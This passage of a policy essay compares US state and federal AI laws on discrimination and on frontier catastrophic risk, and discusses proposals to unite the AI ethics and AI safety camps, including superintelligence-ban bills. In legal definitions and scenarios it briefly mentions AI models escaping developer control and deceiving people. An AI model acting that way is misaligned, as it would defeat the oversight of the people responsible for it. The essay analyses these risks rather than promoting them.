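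US states have usually dealt with the two kinds of harm in separate laws. California's SB 53 covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, or a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Biased hiring software that cost job applicants $2 billion in wages would not meet this definition, because lost wages are not property damage and the rejections would not be a single incident.

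New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same approach. The RAISE Act sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and imposes fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

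Laws on algorithmic discrimination work differently because they apply to employers, banks and other users as well as developers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with certain software to have an independent auditor check it every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

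If the software advances 40 of every 100 white applicants and 28 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The city makes employers publish the ratio but does not forbid them from using software with a low ratio.

Enforcement has been poor. In "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used covered software, but outsiders cannot tell because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

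Colorado passed the most ambitious law, a 2024 act that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed it, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Banks, for example, will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show people the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

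Colorado's new duties help someone who has been turned down and suspects an error in the data. They help much less when the data are correct and the software is biased, because the legislature dropped the general duty to look for discrimination in advance. The headline of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore too generous. Even the weaker law's future is uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state had suspended enforcement after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the earlier act in court. In October, business groups asked the attorney general to change his draft rules and allow more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

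Illinois has laws of both kinds. Its HB 3773, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers when they use AI. Texas has a narrower rule against discrimination. Its HB 149 bans building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove intent.

| Law | Harm that triggers duties | Main duties | Date |
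|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Threats to health, safety or rights in areas such as hiring and credit | Manage risks, check data for bias, allow human oversight | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Large-scale threats to health, safety, rights or society | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
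| California SB 53 | Mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage from a frontier model | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Severe harm from a frontier model | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Severe harm from a frontier model | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
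| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination in employment | Avoid discriminatory effects, notify workers | January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Unequal selection by race or sex | Commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Harmful automated decisions, such as a refused loan | Disclose the use of AI, show the data, allow corrections | January 2027; enforcement suspended |
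| Texas HB 149 | Intentional discrimination, among other abuses | Do not build or use AI for these purposes | January 2026 |

Counting such laws exaggerates how much governments prioritized catastrophic risk. Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was illegal before anyone used AI to make those decisions, and the applicants suing Workday rely mainly on those older laws. Harris pointed out in London that existing consumer protection and privacy rules also apply to AI companies. No comparable body of law required developers to test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, so legislators who worried about that had to write new laws.

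The frontier laws are also little evidence that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the industry was divided over the laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

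### The campaign against "woke" AI

In the United States, the Trump administration retreated from federal rules on AI bias because it saw efforts to correct discrimination in AI as a source of bias themselves. Concern about extinction had little to do with it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he ordered agencies to promote systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

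A July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applied this view to purchasing. It required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. One of its examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. The government still regulated bias in AI, but "bias" now meant political slant or the distortion of facts in the name of diversity. A model could meet the order's requirements and still rate dialect speakers as less employable.

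The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guide to managing AI risks. It also recommended testing frontier models for threats to national security. Someone who read only this plan might conclude that concern about catastrophic risk had replaced concern about present harms.

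But the administration opposed rules against unintentional discrimination well beyond AI. In April 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability wherever possible. Under that doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. It covers written exams and height requirements as well as software. It matters especially for AI, because a program has no intent to prove in court and the employer may not know that it is biased. The order would have weakened protection against biased algorithms even without any concern about superintelligence.

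The federal government then issued an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that the ban might force models to produce false results. When xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, the Justice Department joined on the company's side and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law within weeks. Local businesses had been lobbying against it since 2024, so federal pressure was probably not the only cause and may not have been the main one. Neither xAI's lawsuit nor the department's intervention relied on the idea that extinction mattered more than discrimination.

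### Displacement, parallel growth or another cause

US states come closest to expanding rules on present harms and rules on catastrophic risk together. Illinois adopted rules on AI in employment, then rules on frontier models, and kept both. In October 2025, days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier model law, regulations took effect that apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, Mills reports. Texas, which has no frontier law like those in California and Illinois, adopted a weaker rule on discrimination. If attention to catastrophe crowded out other concerns, states with frontier laws should have been less willing to adopt such rules than states without them.

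Newsom's vetoes in California are more consistent with caution about burdening business than with a fixed ranking of risks. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers use software to fire or discipline workers, saying that it restricted even harmless tools. A critic could say that signing SB 53 had used up his willingness to regulate AI. But he had shown the opposite preference in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier bill, partly because it singled out large models regardless of whether anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

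Partisan politics and business opposition explain the American retreat better than displacement does. The federal government weakened its work on bias and left its safety institute without a permanent head. In March 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill much like Colorado's law, citing the cost to business. In Europe, too, supporters of delaying the high-risk rules cited competitiveness and unfinished standards. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that the safety side had framed prominent government responses, but also found that both sides support many of the same policies. Companies that lobby against audits or disclosure can therefore defeat both sides.

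Displacement is most plausible in the bodies that grew out of Bletchley. Governments focused the summit on frontier AI, the British institute dropped its work on bias, and the second International AI Safety Report gave bias less space. In these cases a fixed budget or page limit forced a choice, much as Richards and colleagues had argued. The sums were modest, and Britain's stated priority was crime and national security, so fear of extinction alone does not explain the change.

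No one can tell from the record which laws legislators would have passed if nobody had warned of catastrophe. Some of the staff who drafted SB 53 might have written a stronger law on hiring instead. But the people who weakened the rules on discrimination wrote that their reasons were cost, competition and "woke" ideology.

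## Proposals and alliances that join the two concerns

The AI ethics and AI safety camps have a practical reason to work together, since the same lobbying can defeat them both. Several writers go further and argue that the opposition between them is a mistake. Some blame stereotypes for it, while others think that ordinary harms and catastrophes have the same causes, or that people can support the same law for different reasons.

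### The false binary

Bristow and colleagues call the division a "false binary" and explain it with research on political conflict. Political scientists call it "sorting" when opinions that could vary independently collect into two opposing packages. Five yes-or-no questions about AI allow 32 combinations of answers, but in a fully sorted debate people hold only two of them. Someone who fears uncontrollable AI and also thinks companies exaggerate what their models can do would have no obvious side to join.

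Sorting makes conflict worse because it removes "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or criticise their own. A safety researcher who treats biased policing software as a serious problem may persuade colleagues who would ignore the same point from an ethics researcher. Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and the Covid pandemic as warnings, because polarisation weakened the public response to both.

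They recommend that more people act as surprising validators, that researchers test disputed claims empirically, and that the public have a formal say, for example through citizens' assemblies. They also want interdisciplinary projects and institutions with separate departments for separate risks. The British institute's decision to stop working on bias shows a weakness in the last idea, since a minister can close one department and keep the others.

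"False" is a strong word for this division, because Bristow and colleagues themselves trace it to real differences. The two sides disagree about whether AI could escape control, and they tend to start from different values. Safety researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers prioritize those already worst off. The large group of researchers who publish on both subjects is better evidence against a strict binary. The hostility is also real. Bristow and colleagues considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and did not name the people who had commented on their drafts.

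Sætra and Danaher suggest that the two sides could find common ground in ordinary risk management. They place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, with extinction tentatively at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organization can plan for both kinds of risk, as when a chemical company prepares for a spill next month and for the eventual failure of its business model. But the two sides disagree about the probabilities needed to fill in the grid. Some critics also consider the choice of which risks to include political, and Sætra and Danaher doubt that people who link the fear of extinction to eugenics would take part.

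### How ordinary harms could add up to collapse

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could cause an existential catastrophe. Most writing on the subject describes what she calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes disaster in one sudden event. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions each weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

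Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. She calls it MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. It unfolds roughly as follows:

1. Different AI systems damage different parts of society. Personalised propaganda makes rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals turn household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.
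2. The damage spreads between economic, political and military systems. Citizens resist surveillance, for example, and governments respond with more of it.
3. Society becomes fragile. People cannot tell real documents from fakes, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
5. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Distrust turns the emergency into riots, and errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks.
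6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why several moderate harms could matter so much together. Suppose a country recovers from a long blackout unless four things all go wrong: engineers cannot restart the grid, banks cannot process payments, the public ignores official instructions, and other countries cannot help. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the probability of all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 40 percent, the probability becomes 0.4⁴, or 2.56 percent, which is 256 times as high. It would be higher still if one failure made the others more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects.

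Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most of those supply chains recovered, which is also evidence of resilience. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers could simulate it and monitor for warning signs. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet use the idea to tell how close a society is to collapse.

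The scenario also depends heavily on its fourth step, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents. That would be a catastrophe by most definitions, and AI safety researchers already worry about such attacks. The earlier harms explain why society fails to recover, but they do not cause the collapse alone.

If Kasirzadeh is right, people who care only about extinction should still care about disinformation and surveillance. Her argument gives them less reason to care about harms that do not threaten society as a whole, and she accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Software that rejects job applicants because of their dialect would matter mainly for its effect on public trust. Many AI ethics researchers object to ranking injustice this way, so they may welcome her conclusion but reject her reason for it.

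### Concentrated power

Another argument for unity is that both kinds of harm come from the same few companies. If language models are stochastic parrots, these companies are pushing unreliable systems into courts and hospitals, and promises of superintelligence help them excuse the damage. If the models are close to superintelligence, the companies are risking everyone's lives without asking them. Either way, the public has good reason to slow the companies down, inspect their work and make them liable for harm. People could campaign together for these measures without settling how capable the models are.

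The 2023 exchange gives the argument some support, because both the pause letter's signatories and Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected to leaving so much power in a few people's hands.

However, some harms arise because power is widely spread. If anyone can download a model that helps make a pathogen, the danger comes from the number of people who have it. Breaking up a large vendor of hiring software would not make the software fair, since a hundred small vendors could train theirs on the same biased records. Concentrated power is a good explanation for why companies race and resist regulation, but it does not explain every harm that either side studies.

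### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021) make a more modest proposal in *Bridging the Gap*, published two months before the parrot paper. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people who disagree about principles agree on a particular rule and leave the argument about principles for later. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit urgent practical problems when nobody expects to resolve the deeper disagreement soon.

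Stix and Maas name four areas of AI policy where this might work. The table gives reasons each side could have to support the same policy.

| Policy | Reason based on present harms | Reason based on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| More caution in publishing research | Criminals could use it against vulnerable people | It could spread the means to build dangerous advanced systems |
| Limits on military AI | Software may misidentify civilians as targets | Automated systems could escalate a war |
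| Measures against disinformation | People make decisions on the basis of lies | A misinformed society responds badly to a crisis |
| Limits on covert surveillance and manipulation | Companies and governments gain unaccountable control over people | One generation could impose its values on all later ones |

Stix and Maas also draw on the history of other technologies. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the field with a crude public image, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to influence policy as a result. In the 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. These cases make the proposal plausible, but a few chosen examples cannot show that unity usually brings success.

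Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it may break down suddenly when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They worry most about agreements on phrases such as "responsible AI development", which commit nobody to anything and hide the disagreement. They want agreements on specific measures, such as a certificate that a product has passed named safety tests.

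Sætra and Danaher suggest that even the critics who refuse to regard AI safety researchers as allies might accept a truce of this kind, which could cover algorithm audits and bans on military uses. They think such a truce is unlikely.

### Policies that force a choice

On some questions the two sides want different rules, so leaving out their reasons does not help them agree. One such question is how many companies should be allowed to build the most advanced systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has an independent 2 percent chance per year of releasing a catastrophic system. With 20 developers, the chance that at least one releases such a system in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. With three, it is about 6 percent. If there were fewer competitors, each might also feel less pressure to cut corners, which would lower the risk further.

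Someone who mainly fears extinction would therefore prefer three developers. But if the technology works as promised, those three companies would control much of the economy, decide which languages and customers to serve, and have enormous influence over the officials who regulate them. That is why people who mainly fear concentrated power would prefer 20 developers, and no regulator can satisfy both groups.

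Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, raises a similar problem. Outside researchers can then examine the model for bias without the developer's permission, but attackers can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Kasirzadeh proposes two levels of oversight. A central authority would monitor the most advanced systems, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material, while separate bodies in each sector would track smaller harms and share their findings. This would keep both kinds of risk from being forgotten, but the central authority would still have to decide how many companies could train the largest models.

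A complete ban avoids the choice of who gets to build the system. This may be why the two sides have formed alliances more easily around bans than around licensing.

Critics also fear that a joint campaign would take up their concerns and later drop them. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that talk of extinction had already "hijacked" the conversation. The fear is reasonable, because a minister ended the British institute's work on bias with an announcement. A law could better protect such work by giving it its own budget and requiring a vote in parliament to end it.

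### Signatures and shared demands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The first signatories included Bengio and Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

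The list shows that fear of superintelligence crosses party lines. It is weaker evidence of an alliance with AI ethics, because none of the people the institute named in its announcement is best known for research on bias or accountability. The statement's only demand was one that many AI safety researchers already supported, and signatories with other concerns about AI could not add demands of their own.

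The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, includes both concerns in its name. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, a few days before France's AI Action Summit. Conferences can start collaborations between researchers who would not otherwise meet, but attending one does not commit anyone to a policy. This one is better judged by whether its participants begin to write papers together.

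*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much more detailed. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), a coalition of conservatives, progressives, trade unions and faith groups announced the 34-principle declaration in March, and Max Tegmark helped coordinate it. The signatories want a ban on superintelligence, off-switches for powerful systems and independent review before companies build systems that may be hard to control. They also want privacy rights, tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, legal liability for developers and an end to AI monopolies.

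The signatories include the campaign group PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, also signed. Sætra and Danaher had listed her among the critics of the 2023 statements on extinction, so her signature is the clearest sign that people from both sides of that dispute can support the same text.

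These shared demands leave out much of AI ethics. The declaration does not mention racial or sexual discrimination, the energy that data centres use, or the workers who label training data. A coalition that includes Bannon may have found those subjects harder to agree on. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need "elaboration" before they could become policy.

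The declaration's organisers published it with a survey of 1,004 likely American voters. Sixty-nine percent wanted a ban on superintelligence until it was proven safe, and 72 percent wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). This format can show which of two positions people prefer, but not how much they would give up for it. The institute was also campaigning for one of the positions.

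In May 2026 support went the other way, from an AI safety organization to a campaign about present harms. In a letter published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a coalition led by labour groups asks Congress to protect workers in any federal AI law. The letter warns that employers' use of AI may expose workers to discrimination. The Future of Life Institute signed after the letter had been delivered, which required little of it, but it was supporting a demand that others had written.

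### From a data centre moratorium to a superintelligence ban

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combined the two sets of demands in a bill that would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, the safeguards would have to ensure that AI products do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity", that workers share in the economic gains, and that data centres do not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. The findings in his office's draft text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begin with experts' warnings of catastrophic consequences.

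This design makes it harder to drop any of the critics' concerns, because the moratorium would continue until Congress had dealt with all of them. But Congress could still pass weak safeguards and declare the conditions met.

Sanders's next bill was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced on 3 September and released on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

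Sanders and Casar argued for banning artificial superintelligence on democratic as well as safety grounds. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". He also told reporters that AI could endanger democratic institutions and the financial system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The concern about democracy also appears in the definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which counts a system as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

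The September bill joins the two sides more in its argument than in its demands. The summary contains no provisions on jobs, wages or discrimination. Sanders's wider campaign and the March bill include labour concerns, but the September bill would protect workers only as it would protect everyone else, through a ban.

The definitions are also very broad. Another test for superintelligence is whether a system matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which the best models of late 2026 arguably do. The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons. A libertarian critic pointed out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that one of these traits is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors had said existing models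 already had.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. He and the critic could both be right, because the bill could make the leading chatbots illegal while spam filters stayed legal. The sponsors may want that result, since they also want a pause. But the bill's definition of a precursor, any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, is too vague for a law that could send engineers to prison. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

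The bill also revealed the limits of some earlier agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI had signed the March declaration, which demands a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. When Sanders and Casar proposed a legal ban, the group praised them for acting but wanted "a more measured approach". Stix and Maas had warned that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about the measure to carry it out.

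In November Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. A narrower bill would be easier to pass and probably easier to enforce. It would also contain even less written for unions or civil rights groups, so their support would depend on what Congress offered them elsewhere. By early December the original bill had not become law.

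### Critics who accept that AI is advancing

Some people take AI's progress seriously without fearing extinction. In February 2026, Salvaggio opened an essay by stating that "AI technology is advancing". He distinguished between evaluating a model and criticising the system around it. People can object to how a model's maker collected the training data even if the model may write working code. In December, Salvaggio still rejected predictions of mass extinction and mocked Coxon for treating science fiction as evidence.

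New mathematical proofs do not refute this position, but accepting that models are advancing makes extinction harder to dismiss without a separate argument. Someone who thinks AI can do very little has a simple reason not to fear it. Salvaggio needs a different reason, such as the physical obstacles that Richards and colleagues describe. Refuting Coxon's poor argument from science fiction does not refute the better arguments.

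The essay was partly a reply to "The left is missing out on AI", published in 2026 by Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy. Transformer argued that many people on the left underrate the technology and so have too little influence over it. Salvaggio asked whether better products vindicated the whole AI project. The two positions are compatible, because a critic can accept that autonomous agents work and still oppose what companies do with them. Critics who call every model a fancy autocomplete will be badly prepared for a debate about those agents. Sanders's bills also show that part of the American left was not underrating AI.

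In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) criticise both people who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss language models and people who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. They ask what kind of work the models do and "at whose cost", especially when the models displace intellectual and caring work that women have mostly done. Their question is a good reason to keep studying labour whatever the models can do, but it helps less with catastrophic risk, where the harm depends on what future models will be capable of.

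On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) on AI and human dignity. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of workers in the industrial age (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The choice of date placed AI in a long Catholic tradition of teaching about labour and capital.

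Leo writes that technology is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it", as quoted in the Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*. He does not treat it as evil or as humanity's enemy. AI ethics researchers have long made a similar point about training data and software design. The encyclical also compares AI to the Tower of Babel and condemns "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak". Salvaggio welcomed the encyclical with relief because an institution had finally recognised AI as a tool for consolidating power.

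UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, so a commentary that shares the encyclical's title, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is wrong to describe the Church as the first major institution to offer ethical guidance for the age of AI. The encyclical's influence is more likely to come from its audience than from being first, since many of its readers would never read a conference paper or a campaigner's open letter. Leo also set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions. It can coordinate the Church's work but has no power over the companies he criticised.
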